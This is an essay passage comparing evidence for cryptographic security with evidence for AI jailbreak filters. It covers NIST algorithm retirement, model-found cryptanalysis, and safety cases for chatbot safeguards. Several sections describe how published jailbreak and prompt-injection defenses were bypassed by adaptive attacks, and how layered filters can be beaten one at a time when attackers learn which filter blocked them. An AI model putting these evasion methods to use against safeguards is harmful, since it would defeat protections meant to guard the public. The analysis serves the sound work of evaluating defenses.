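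Analysts broke 21 of the 69 in the first round, which lasted about 13 months, so p(13) is about 0.30, close to the first-year figure for AES. By the cutoff, about 71 months after the deadline, the share was 0.48. Using 0.48 for p(∞) in the formula gives 0.17/0.70, or 25 percent, as in the second row. The true p(∞) can only be higher. The risk fell from about 28 percent a year in the first round to about 6 percent a year afterward, which is still a lot for an algorithm that people may use for decades.

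The data contradict all three of the hopeful hypotheses that Bernstein stated for comparison. Each put the chance that a submission is secure at 90 percent or more. The first covered all submissions, the second those that survived a round of public review, and the third those that an organization then selected with security as its priority.

Surprisingly, the submissions NIST advanced did worse than those it dropped. Bernstein calculated that choosing 28 of the 48 at random would have gone this badly less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats the breaks as independent, and he points out that they weren't. One paper broke all four advanced submissions that use rank-metric codes, a type of error-correcting code, and another broke both LEDAkem and LEDApkc. The ten broken submissions that NIST had advanced came from six discoveries, and the two it had dropped came from one. Six discoveries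 against one is much weaker evidence that NIST chose badly than ten broken submissions against two.

The same dependence could suddenly raise the count. Twelve of the 28 advanced submissions, including Kyber and Dilithium, use lattices, and lattice attacks improved every year from 2018 to 2023.

Bernstein offers two explanations for whatever real difference remains. NIST may have favored fast designs that were also weaker, or its choices may have attracted analysts who then found flaws. If the second is right, the dropped designs were no safer, and people had stopped looking at them.

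At least one later break supports the second explanation. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model recovered the secret key of KINDI, an encryption scheme that NIST dropped after the first round and that Bernstein listed as unbroken. KINDI had lasted more than eight years before this attack, which defeats the security its designers claimed. If the attack meets Bernstein's definition, as it seems to, the totals rise to 34 of 69 and 13 of 48, and the number of broken submissions among those NIST dropped rises from 2 of 20 to 3 of 20.

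### MD5 and SIKE

The hash function MD5 appeared in 1992 with the claim that finding a collision would take 2^64 operations. Within a few years, cryptanalysts warned that known techniques would probably produce collisions. A team led by Xiaoyun Wang publicly broke it 12 years after publication. Others extended the attack until they could forge the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity.

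By 2002 the design had gone ten years without a break, but anyone who had read the warnings would have expected trouble. A design's age should therefore count for less when experts have already identified a dangerous structure in it.

MD5 also shows the weakness of Bernstein's optimistic assumption. In 2012 researchers announced that malware called Flame had been exploiting MD5 collisions since at least 2010. An analysis that Bernstein cites found that Flame's creators had used a variant of the attack unknown to the public, and that it was reasonable to think they had developed it before the public version appeared. The date a break becomes public is therefore only the latest date it could have been discovered.

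The break of SIKE came with less warning. SIKE was based on SIDH, a 2011 key-agreement method that uses isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. It had small keys, Google and Cloudflare tried it in a large experiment, and its supporters advertised it as "a decade unscathed". In 2022 NIST called it attractive and kept it under study. A few weeks later, 11 years after SIDH appeared, two teams independently published fast attacks. One team broke the smallest version then proposed in about ten minutes on a single processor core, and the largest was later broken in even less time.

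Some experts had doubts about SIKE, but attacks on it had not improved step by step as attacks on AES have. The annual break rate therefore averages over very different designs. For a design like AES, where attacks improve slowly and reach only some of the rounds, the chance of a break next year is probably much lower than the average. For a design with a special algebraic structure, there may be little evidence about whether a break is near.

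### Three re-evaluations of machine learning defenses

Researchers in machine learning have no survey like Bernstein's, but they have repeatedly gone back to published defenses with better attacks.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They were all the accepted defenses that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, except those with certificates. Seven relied on distorted gradients, the problem described earlier as gradient masking. Before the conference opened, the researchers had defeated six of these seven completely and one partly. The other two defenses used adversarial training, the method behind the old models that researchers still use as test targets.

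Two years later Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues defeated 13 defenses from leading conferences. By then researchers knew they should test against adaptive attacks, and most of the 13 papers included such tests, but the tests were too weak. Tramèr and his colleagues had to design a separate attack for almost every defense, so no standard procedure would have exposed them all.

In the third re-evaluation, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defenses of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and bypassed all of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. The team used gradient-based attacks, a language model trained to propose attacks, an evolutionary search over candidate prompts, and a contest with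 more than 500 human participants. For each defense, it chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work.

The first tests of two defenses in that study revealed little about how well they would resist new attacks. Both defenses are meant to keep a model following the user's instructions when it reads outside text. Attacks from a fixed, known set had success rates as low as 1 percent. An attack that adapted to each defense succeeded more than 95 percent of the time, and contest participants found 265 successful attacks on one defense and 178 on the other.

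The same study argues that evaluation had become worse over the previous decade. Many papers on language models reuse a fixed list of jailbreaks that worked against earlier systems and that the new defense may have learned to recognize.

### Learned defenses in the formula

The formula requires two numbers, and nobody has measured either one for learned defenses. Suppose 60 percent of new defenses are broken within a year and 95 percent are broken eventually. Of 100 defenses, 40 survive the first year and 35 of those are broken later, so a defense that survives its first year still has a 35/40, or 87.5 percent, chance of being broken.

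The result depends heavily on both assumptions, as the next table shows. Its last row uses the post-quantum figures.

| Fall within a year | Fall eventually | Chance that a one-year survivor is breakable |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 95 percent | 93 percent |
| 60 percent | 95 percent | 87.5 percent |
| 90 percent | 95 percent | 50 percent |
| 60 percent | 78 percent | 45 percent |
| 30 percent | 48 percent (so far) | 26 percent |

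The first three rows have the same eventual failure rate. Of these, the third has the most trustworthy surviving defenses because the most defenses fail early there, and attackers who find most of the flaws quickly leave few to be found later. Surviving defenses may therefore be more reliable in a field where many new defenses break within months than in a field where few do.

The 95 percent is only a guess. Across the three re-evaluations, 32 of 34 defenses were broken, or 94 percent, but this is not a failure rate for defenses in general. Tramèr and his colleagues chose their 13 to teach other researchers how to design attacks, and included only defenses they could break. Nasr and his colleagues chose their 12 to cover a range of techniques. People who want to demonstrate a problem also tend to pick targets they expect to break.

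The 2018 study comes closest to a fair sample because it covered nearly every defense of one kind at one conference. Its result, seven of nine, gives the 78 percent in the fourth row. With only nine cases, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 97 percent. The study is also limited to image classifiers from a single year.

A fair sample would be relatively cheap. Researchers could draw 30 defenses at random from all those published in a year and give each two weeks of an expert's time, whether or not it looked promising. At the $250,000 a year assumed earlier, this would cost about $290,000. If 27 of the 30 were broken, the true share of that year's defenses that attackers with that budget could break would lie between about 73 and 98 percent. The organizers could return to the survivors a year later to get the second number in the formula.

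The two fields also count different things as breaks. Bernstein's tallies include attacks that nobody could carry out, while the re-evaluations count attacks that people ran, most of which succeeded nearly every time. If researchers judged learned defenses by the cryptographic standard, almost none would last a day. The comparison therefore favors machine learning, yet its defenses still do far worse.

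### Age and effort

A defense may be unbroken only because nobody has seriously attacked it. Suppose that 90 of 100 published defenses are breakable, and that experts seriously attack 30 of the 100, chosen at random, and break 95 percent of the breakable ones. They break about 26, leaving 74 unbroken. Of the 70 that nobody seriously attacked, 90 percent are breakable, compared with about 31 percent of the four or so that withstood an expert attack. A customer who knows only that a defense has no published break can't tell which group it belongs to.

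Calendar time is a poor measure of effort. KINDI's eight years probably included little analysis after NIST dropped it, while AES gets a good deal every year. Bernstein's model uses months because they are easier to count. It would be a better guide if M were the number of expert hours, but analysts rarely record those. The three re-evaluations of machine learning defenses don't provide them either, since *The Attacker Moves Second* tested whether the defenses could be broken, not how much work it would take, and allowed the attackers large computing budgets.

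Another model, which Bernstein discusses, accounts for effort. It assumes that every cryptographic design is breakable, and that the chance of finding the break rises toward 100 percent as people spend more time searching, at a different rate for each design. Bernstein objects that no result could refute this, because a break confirms the model and an unbroken design can always be explained by a very low rate. One useful idea in the model is that a failed search is stronger evidence when the search was long compared with the time such a break usually takes. Estimating that time requires data on many designs of the same kind.

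Such data might show that learned defenses fail quickly once a competent attacker starts. Cryptographers usually need years to break a design that has survived its first year. By contrast, the 2018 re-evaluation covered nine defenses in one paper, and the UK's AI Security Institute needed hours to break each model. Surviving a month of skilled attack could therefore be stronger evidence for a filter than for a new cipher, because most flawed filters would be broken in that time. However, few defenses get a month of skilled attack.

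### Attacks that language models have found

In March 2026, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* still concluded that large language models "cannot attack the mathematical algorithm layer" of cryptography. Its argument relied on proofs that transformers, the networks behind language models, cannot chain together functions with large numbers of possible inputs, while AES chains ten or more rounds. But a model can write and run a program to compute the rounds instead of computing them itself, then use the results to choose its next idea.

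Four months later Anthropic announced two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was the faster attack on seven rounds of AES described earlier, and the other weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme in a separate NIST competition. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years before the model found the attack in 60 hours. Each attack cost about $100,000 in computing fees, roughly what five months of a skilled person's time would cost at the rate assumed above. The researcher who supervised the work on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices.

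The attack on HAWK exploits a symmetry that nobody had noticed. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered a key for HAWK-256, a version meant to challenge analysts, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK remained a candidate in NIST's process, and Anthropic said that the attack did not extend to other lattice schemes.

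Fluri and colleagues tested five language models more systematically, on 191 tasks drawn mainly from losing candidates in four NIST competitions. Each model received a scheme's source code and had to write a program that attacked it. A separate computer held the secret key and answered only the queries that the rules allowed. The researchers then reran the program with fresh keys. If a random guess had a 50% chance of being right, the program had to win at least 17 of 20 games, which random guessing would achieve in about one of every 1,000 sets of 20.

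Practical attacks were already public for 49 schemes. The models broke between 32 and 42 of these, and Claude Mythos 5 broke the most. The models may have recalled some of the attacks from published papers, so Fluri and colleagues included one scheme, AIMer, whose practical attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The paper describing that attack gives two methods, and the simpler one needs about 109 different public values for the same secret. Two of the six models tested on AIMer found a related method that worked with 25, and none succeeded with 15. No model reproduced the paper's second, more powerful method.

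The models also failed on three of the 49, including SIKE. They often identified the right kind of weakness but could not turn it into a working program in the time allowed. A test like this in 2021 might or might not have led people to doubt SIKE.

The other 142 schemes had, with four exceptions, no known practical attack. The models broke 14 of them at full strength, but the number needs some care:

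- Two had a flaw in the design itself, SpoC and KINDI.
- Two, LIMA and DAGS, had specifications that left out a necessary step, so a faithful program could still be insecure.
- Ten had bugs in the code that the designers supplied. A correct program would resist those attacks.

SpoC, a cipher for small devices that also detects tampering, had faced only partial attacks in its 2019 competition. Its 128-bit version skips an initial scrambling step when the message and its accompanying data are both empty, which lets an attacker recover the whole key with two queries. Two models found this attack independently. KINDI's designers omitted a standard check because they had a proof that their scheme was secure without it, but the proof contained an error.

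Fluri and colleagues also produced easier versions of the 142 schemes by reducing rounds, keys or other parameters. The best model broke about 36 percent of the easy versions, 17 percent of the hard ones and 9 percent at full strength. Some breaks of the easier versions exploited errors that the reduction had introduced. Full-strength AES was not among the schemes broken.

*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a preprint dated November 2026, goes further against the standard algorithms, but only in shortened versions. It describes thirteen results on Keccak, the design behind SHA-3, and on hash functions built from AES-128. The researchers include Wang, who led the team that broke MD5. In their method, which they call "wishful cryptanalysis", language models search for attacks on versions small enough that a computer can run the attacks, and move to larger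 versions only after an attack has worked. Model fees for all thirteen results came to less than $1,000, not counting the cost of the computers that ran the attacks.

One of these results, a collision on six rounds of Keccak with an 800-bit state, solved a puzzle that Keccak's designers had posted in 2011. Anyone can check it by hashing the two published messages and comparing the outputs. The next table lists it with the other main attacks that language models found.

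| Target | Version that fell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | HAWK-256, a challenge version | Key found in under 4 hours |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
| SpoC | Full 128-bit version | Key found with two queries |
| KINDI | Full strength | Key found by an attacker who can submit ciphertexts for decryption |
| Keccak, 800-bit state | 6 of 22 rounds, reduced security setting | Collision, at about 2^49 operations instead of 2^80 |
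| Keccak, 1,600-bit state | 6 of 24 rounds, reduced security setting | Collision, more than 1,000 times cheaper than before |
| Hashing with AES-128, first method | 7 of 10 rounds | Collision in seconds on a laptop, if the attacker picks the starting value |
| Hashing with AES-128, first method | 6 of 10 rounds | Collision with a fixed starting value |
| Hashing with AES-128, second method | 6 of 10 rounds | Collision in about 5 minutes, if the attacker picks the starting value |

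The remaining results from Liu and colleagues include collisions on five or fewer rounds and attacks that recover an input from an output. Two of these recovery attacks work only with round constants outside the normal range, and the preprint labels them accordingly.

None of this breaks SHA-3 or AES as people use them. SHA-3 keeps at least 448 bits of its state out of direct contact with the message, while the versions that were broken at six rounds protected only 160 bits. The AES results don't reveal anyone's key, because they concern hashing, where the attacker knows or controls every input, including what would normally be the secret key. The preprint by Liu and colleagues is an early preview, but its collisions are easy to check.

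### How faster analysis changes an old record

Models that work around the clock increase the analysis done each year, which makes breaks more likely in the near future and surviving designs more trustworthy. Suppose 30 of 100 unbroken designs have a hidden flaw, and a year of ordinary analysis has a 10 percent chance of finding any particular flaw. After one year, about 3 designs would be broken, and about 28 percent of the rest would be flawed. If models multiplied the effort by ten, about 20 designs would be broken in that year, and about 13 percent of the rest would be flawed.

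Older failed attacks also become a smaller share of the total evidence. If one year of analysis with models is worth ten earlier years, then the 25 years of failed attacks on AES are worth two and a half years of analysis with models. Those attacks still count as evidence, but a design with five years of analysis with models might have a stronger record than a much older one.

However, ten times the effort may not equal ten independent attempts if it comes from running similar models. Fluri and colleagues found that their five models identified largely the same weaknesses and differed mainly in whether they could finish the attack. The tests also left out two of the strongest models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, because their safeguards blocked the work. An attacker whose model lacks such safeguards might go further, so the public results probably understate what is possible.

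Long records without a break can also look better than they are because analysts give up on attacks they believe are impossible. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for a better attack on AES, it first responded that further improvement was impossible, according to The Decoder, and began looking for new ideas only after a researcher urged it to. Liu and colleagues saw this often enough to name it "authority hallucination", in which a model abandons a route because published papers describe it as blocked. Their system includes an agent whose only task is to challenge such claims, and separate referees who check the results without seeing the discussion. Human analysts presumably avoid routes described as blocked too. Some years without a break may therefore reflect a shared belief that a design is strong rather than new failed attempts to break it.

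Faster testing could make up for some of the evidence lost when a learned defense is retrained often. In the earlier illustration, a month of testing had a 30 percent chance of finding a serious flaw if there was one, and a filter that survived the month still had about a 41 percent chance of being flawed. Ten times as much independent testing in the same month would reduce that to about 3 percent. A company could then replace its filter every month and still have decent evidence about each version. It would need testers who adapt to each new filter, and as of late 2025 people were still better at this than programs. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that expert humans routinely found attacks on language models where automated methods had failed.

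## Retiring broken algorithms, and claims with an expiry date

A company that tests every new filter thoroughly still has to decide how long to rely on the results. Cryptographers have faced the same question for decades, because algorithms such as MD5 became unsafe while people were still using them. NIST publishes dates after which government agencies must stop using an aging algorithm, and developers could attach similar dates to claims about a filter.

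### How NIST retired SHA-1 and triple DES

NIST standardized the hash function SHA-1 in 1995. Its output has 160 bits, so finding a collision should take about 2^80 operations. In 2005 cryptanalysts announced a faster attack, though nobody could yet carry it out. In March 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical, and to use SHA-2 for them after 2010 (NIST, 2022).

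That instruction covered only uses that need collision resistance. A forger who finds two documents with the same hash can persuade someone to sign the harmless one, then attach the signature to the other. Collisions don't help an attacker in this way when software uses a hash function to derive keys or authenticate messages with a secret key, so NIST still allowed SHA-1 for those purposes.

The schedule slipped, and NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for signatures in 2013, with limited exceptions, according to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022). Agencies that met the 2013 deadline stopped signing with SHA-1 about four years before the attack became practical in 2017. Attacks on other uses of SHA-1 have since become more severe, and NIST now plans to end all new use by December 31, 2030, 25 years after the first attack. After that date, the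 federal government will not buy cryptographic modules that still use SHA-1, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030*.

Triple DES was an interim replacement for DES, whose key was too short. It solved that problem by running DES three times with two or three different keys, but it still encrypts 64 bits at a time, so its output blocks start to repeat much sooner than those of AES. In some common ways of using a block cipher, a repeated block reveals the difference between two pieces of the message. After q blocks, the chance of a repeat is at most about q²/2^65.

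NIST (2023) describes how it tightened its rules on triple DES. In 2012 it limited the three-key version to 2^32 blocks, or 34 gigabytes, at which point the chance of a repeated block is roughly 40 percent. In 2017 it cut the limit to 2^20 blocks, or 8 megabytes, which lowers the chance to about one in 34 million. It also banned the two-key version. In 2019 it announced that agencies could encrypt with triple DES only through 2023, and it withdrew the standard on January 1, 2024.

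*Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a draft revision of NIST's guidance, defines the four terms NIST uses for an algorithm's status.

| Status | Meaning | SHA-1 for signatures | Three-key triple DES for encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Agencies may use it under the usual guidance | Until 2011 | Until 2019, with data limits |
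| Deprecated | Agencies may use it, but must weigh a security risk | 2011 to 2013 | 2019 through 2023 |
| Disallowed | Agencies may not use it for this purpose | From 2013, with limited exceptions | From 2024 |
| Legacy use | Agencies may only process data that they protected earlier | Checking old signatures | Decrypting old data |

Legacy use doesn't restore lost protection. Barker and Roginsky advise agencies to trust data processed in this way no more than unprotected data. Encrypted data is at risk even if its owner never decrypts it, because an attacker may have kept a copy of the ciphertext. A withdrawal date therefore protects only future messages.

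NIST also retires algorithms that nobody has broken, because computers get faster. Roginsky and Vassilev (2015) said that one reason to move to stronger algorithms was that 80-bit security was inadequate, and that plans for the move were first announced in 2005. Agencies now need at least 112 bits, and the 2024 draft discusses a move to 128.

### Systems that can change algorithms

A retirement date is useful only if people can meet it. Crypto agility is the ability to replace algorithms without rebuilding a system, and NIST finished a paper on it in December 2025 (AmandaK, 2026, *NIST finalizes Cybersecurity Whitepaper 39*).

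A simple way to make algorithms easier to replace is to label each encrypted message with the name of its algorithm. When a browser connects to a server, each lists the algorithms it supports, and the connection uses one that appears on both lists. Engineers can then add a new algorithm years before they remove the old one. Replacing an algorithm is much harder on a device whose chip can run only one cipher.

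When two sides negotiate which algorithm to use, an attacker who can tamper with their lists of supported algorithms may steer them to the weakest one they share. Good protocols have the two sides check afterward that they saw the same lists, but engineers can rule out the attack only by deleting the weak algorithm. That is one reason to set a firm date for retiring an algorithm, and not just recommend a better one.

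### Why a hybrid survives if either part does

People who don't fully trust a new algorithm can combine it with an old one. In a hybrid key exchange, a browser and a server agree on one secret, a, with an elliptic-curve method, and on another, b, with a newer method such as Kyber. They then compute the key for their conversation as

K = H(a, b, t),

where H is a hash function and t is a record of the messages they exchanged.

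Suppose an attacker has completely broken Kyber and knows b, but cannot find a. The proof treats H as a table of random numbers, as in the proof for RSA signatures. The attacker can read the entry K only by looking it up with the correct a, which would mean she has broken the elliptic-curve method as well. Otherwise, K looks like any other random number to her. The same reasoning applies if she has broken the elliptic-curve method but not Kyber, so nobody can learn anything about K without breaking both.

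The designers could skip the hash and combine a and b bit by bit, as in a one-time pad. If a is 1011 and b is 0110, K is 1101. An eavesdropper who knows only b still learns nothing about K. But if the server reuses its keys, an attacker who knows b and can obtain the results of other exchanges can recover K. She resends the original elliptic-curve message with a new Kyber message whose secret, 0011, she knows. The server computes 1000, and she removes 0011 to get a = 1011. She then combines a with b to get the original K. Hashing both secrets with t prevents this because any change to the messages produces an unrelated key.

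Google and Cloudflare combined SIKE with an elliptic-curve method in their experiment, so the 2022 break of SIKE did not by itself expose that traffic. The two methods in such a hybrid can still share a non-mathematical weakness, such as a faulty random number generator.

### Two filters in a row

Developers often put several learned defenses around a chatbot for the same reason that cryptographers use hybrids, but the chatbot gets less protection. A hybrid is secure as long as one of its parts is sound, and an attacker's chance of guessing a sound part's secret is around 2^-128, whereas every known filter misses a noticeable share of attacks.

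As with the stacked filters described earlier, the combined miss rate depends on whether the filters miss the same messages. If two filters each miss 10 percent of harmful messages, the pair misses 1 percent when their failures are independent and 10 percent when both miss the same messages. If the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, the pair misses 5 percent. The combined rate could be below 1 percent if the developer trains the second filter specifically on what the first one misses.

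*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's test, compares layered safeguards to a plane that can land after one engine fails. This redundancy works well when engines fail for unrelated reasons, but contaminated fuel can stop both.

The evidence on which case is closer to the truth is indirect. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built and attacked an open-source set of layered filters, and they describe the security of such arrangements as unclear and little tested. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an account of the International AI Safety Report, mentions tests in which layered protections failed when attackers targeted each filter in turn.

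An attacker can sometimes defeat filters by working on them one at a time, even if they fail independently. Suppose there are two filters, and one attempt in 1,000 gets past each. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs about a million attempts to get past both. If she can tell which filter stopped her, and can combine a method for beating one with a method for beating the other, she needs about 2,000. A developer can make this harder by giving the same refusal, after the same delay, whichever filter blocked the attempt.

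Timm and colleagues also found that different companies' models share weaknesses. Three jailbreak techniques consistently raised success rates on both of the weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, across subjects. Other techniques helped against only one model or in some subjects. The study tested whole models, not two filters around the same model, but filters trained on similar examples are probably at least as alike.

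By contrast, the two models that withstood every attack in the same test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came from developers that had spent more than a year improving layered defenses. The test used fixed attacks, which don't adjust to a model's replies. Layers therefore seem to work well against known attacks, and the joint failure rate against them may be near 1 percent. An attacker who adapts will look for the one message needed to fool every layer, so developers should assume a joint failure rate much nearer 10 percent unless they have measured otherwise.

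Layers that examine different things should have fewer failures in common. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's private reasoning and internal activity as well as its inputs and outputs. A user might disguise a request so that an input filter doesn't recognize it, but the model has to understand the request to answer it, and its reasoning may reveal the subject.

### Patching a jailbreak and replacing a cipher

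Companies can repair a chatbot much faster than governments can retire a hash function. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers can usually implement a fix once they learn about a jailbreak. A company that runs its filter on its own servers can remove the old version for everybody on the same day, while nobody could recall every device that uses triple DES. Developers who publish a model's weights lose this advantage.

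A patch usually achieves less than a replacement. When Timm and colleagues collected jailbreaks from public sources, they expected companies to have blocked the widely shared prompts, so they wrote new ones that used the same underlying mechanisms. Many of these worked.

Retraining can also move a weakness. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5. An expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological subjects on the older model and none on the newer one. In each of the other four areas, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more.

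Triple DES was cryptography's nearest equivalent to a patch. It kept the old cipher and fixed the most obvious fault, the short key, but it also kept the small block size, which eventually led NIST to limit its use to 8 megabytes of data per key. AES replaced the whole design and corrected both faults. Although Triple DES was an interim solution, it lasted 19 years after NIST withdrew DES, which is a reason to set an end date for temporary measures when they are introduced.

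### Safety cases and standards for safeguards

A company that wants others to rely on its filter has to connect its tests to a decision about whether the system is safe enough to release. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following the UK Ministry of Defence, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

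Suppose the claim is that a bridge can carry 40-ton trucks until next year's inspection, and the evidence is that it carried 60 tons in a test last week. The argument from the evidence to the claim assumes that no heavier truck will cross and that the steel won't weaken much in a year. Stating these assumptions lets other engineers question them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a procedure for developers. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes them, and gathers evidence that they work. The developer then plans how to keep checking them after release and justifies its conclusion.

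Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through these steps for an imaginary developer. The main claim is that the chatbot, with its safeguards, does not add more than a set amount, T, to the expected harm. The argument breaks this into smaller claims:

1. The chatbot can add that much risk only by helping people with little expertise along one particular route to harm.
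2. Tests give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead, and that estimate is below T.
3. If the risk rises toward T, the developer will correct the problem within one month.
4. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the chatbot is available.

For the tests, hired experts try to get answers to a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each request takes them. The experts must be more skilled than the expected attackers, be paid well for succeeding and own no stake in the company. The developer adds successful jailbreaks to its training data every 24 hours but doesn't otherwise train on the testers' messages, since training on them would make the filter look better against the testers than against other attackers.

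The recorded times then go into a model of attackers' behavior. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 60 requests and can use three a day, so he would need 20 days with an unprotected chatbot. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, he needs 60. If six people a year would persist for 20 days and only one for 60, the safeguards reduce the number who get all their answers from six a year to one. The published formula for the risk without any chatbot must contain a mistake, because it uses the success rates for people who have an unprotected one. Taken literally, it would make every safeguarded chatbot appear to reduce risk.

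Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It also depends on harm taking a long time and many requests. If one answer were enough to cause a disaster, a correction within a month would be too late.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard sets a lower bar, resistance to combinations of widely available jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues say that passing does not guarantee security, but that a system that fails has holes attackers can exploit and other companies already know how to close. The 67 techniques they list give more than 100 million valid combinations, of which they tested 1,500.

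Grading errors make a pass even weaker evidence. In a sample of 600 replies that people had also labeled, the automatic grader missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks. If its errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 95 percent of requests would score about 73 percent, just under the 75 percent needed to count as universal. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have missed some universal jailbreaks, but think the comparison between models still holds.

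Their cost estimates also show why a test needs a defined attacker. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice with less than $30,000 to spend. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for the strongest models, so this novice could afford more expensive attacks that the test did not rule out.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, measures how much a system's safety score falls when testers add known jailbreaks. Developers' own reports are harder to compare because, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out, companies usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and measure a model against its predecessor. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends shared benchmarks that also measure how often safeguards block harmless requests, with separate results for each major way a company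 offers the model.

### One claim written out

A claim that survives from one report to the next needs more detail than "extensively tested". An imaginary company might write:

*During June 2026, version V of our filter, as used in our public chatbot, withstood 1,200 hours of attack by 12 outside experts. They had the design documents and saw the filter's score for every message, but did not have its weights. A break meant one method that produced usable answers to more than 10 of 50 listed requests, as judged by a named panel under published rules.*

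The evidence would be the testers' logs, their contracts and the panel's decisions. The argument would be that testers with this much skill, access and time would probably have found any method that was easy to find. The next table compares the claim with the five conditions for trusting failed attacks.

| Condition | What the company provides | What is still weak |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | A hash of the weights and settings, and an archived copy | The evidence loses value when the company retrains the filter |
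| Agreed meaning of a break | A threshold and rules set before testing | The panel can make mistakes, and nine usable answers would not count |
| Able and motivated attackers | Experienced outsiders and a large prize | The company chose them and withheld the weights |
| Publication of breaks | Contracts that let testers announce a break after 30 days | Someone outside the program may keep a jailbreak secret |
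| Large and lasting effort | 1,200 hours | One month, compared with 25 years for AES |

If experts like these find breaks at a steady rate, 1,200 hours without one gives 95 percent confidence that a break takes more than about 400 hours on average. At $250,000 a year, or about $125 an hour, an attacker would have to spend more than about $50,000 on average, and the company spent $150,000 to show this. By this reasoning, a developer always has to pay for about three times as many hours of failed attacks as it wants to claim a break takes on average. Cryptographers avoid this by attacking shortened ciphers and calculating how the work grows with each round.

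The steady rate is a generous assumption, because twelve people working 100 hours each may try many of the same ideas, and none of them would complete an attack that takes one person 300 hours to develop. The company could check its testers by secretly giving them a copy of the filter with a known weakness and recording how long they take to find it. A planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one, but if a team never found it, that team's failure to find other weaknesses would be little evidence that the filter is secure.

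The claim doesn't show that no jailbreak exists, or that the filter would resist someone who had stolen its weights. If the testers wrote only in English, it doesn't cover other languages. It also doesn't show that the chatbot is safe to release, which depends partly on what an attacker could do with the answers.

### How much survival should count

One view is that every failed attack counts as evidence for a defense, but counts for less if the testers duplicated each other's work, had limited access or tested an older version. Clymer and colleagues' method fits this view, since each extra hour of testing changes the estimate of risk. The opposing view is that a defense's survival is not evidence until it has withstood a set amount of skilled attack. Supporters of this view can point out that researchers have broken most of the defenses they seriously attacked.

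To see where the two views differ, suppose that 95 of 100 new filters have a flaw that experts would find in an average of 100 hours.

| Effective hours without a break | Chance that the filter has such a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95 percent |
| 50 | 92 percent |
| 100 | 87 percent |
| 300 | 49 percent |
| 600 | 4.5 percent |

The first 100 hours hardly change the answer, so treating them as no evidence is a reasonable approximation. After 600 hours, both views would accept the filter if its flaws are this easy to find. They disagree between 100 and 600 hours, and about how many independent hours the claimed hours are worth. If the 1,200 hours in the written claim are worth 600 independent ones, the filter has a 4.5 percent chance of being flawed, but if they are worth only 300, the chance is 49 percent.

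The threshold is the better rule for deciding whether to release a dangerous system, because a company gets no credit for a token test. Its main weakness is that somebody has to choose the number, and a company that does so after seeing the results can pick one it has already passed. The discounted figure is more useful for comparing two filters that have both been tested extensively.

Rescorla is more skeptical of both. He calls guardrails on hosted models modestly effective in a continuing arms race. For AI agents, he recommends assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. A company that followed this advice would treat the written claim as a reason to expect fewer incidents, but would still design the rest of the system to limit the damage if the filter failed.

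### Expiry dates and events that reopen a claim

The example safety case already has a kind of expiry date, because its estimate covers only the next month. Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards after someone released a universal jailbreak. With their inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the limit. If the company needs one month to respond, it has at most two months to discover the problem. Two months would therefore be a sensible maximum life for a claim under those inputs, and a more dangerous chatbot would need a shorter one.

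Some events should reopen a claim before its date:

- The company changes the filter's weights or settings, or the model behind it.
- Somebody reports a universal jailbreak against this version or a close relative.
- Researchers publish a new way around similar safeguards. UK AISI lists such outside developments among the reasons to test a system again.
- The company offers the chatbot in a new form, for example with image input or fewer restrictions for approved customers.
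- New evidence shows that the model could help attackers more than the company thought. GovAI recommends that safeguard requirements become stricter as this help increases.

After a reopening event, the claim could become deprecated in NIST's sense, meaning that customers could keep using the filter at their own risk while testers examined it. If the testers confirmed a break, or if nobody repeated the tests by the expiry date, the company could no longer cite the claim. NIST similarly moved modules that encrypt with triple DES to a historical list after 2023, where people can still look them up.

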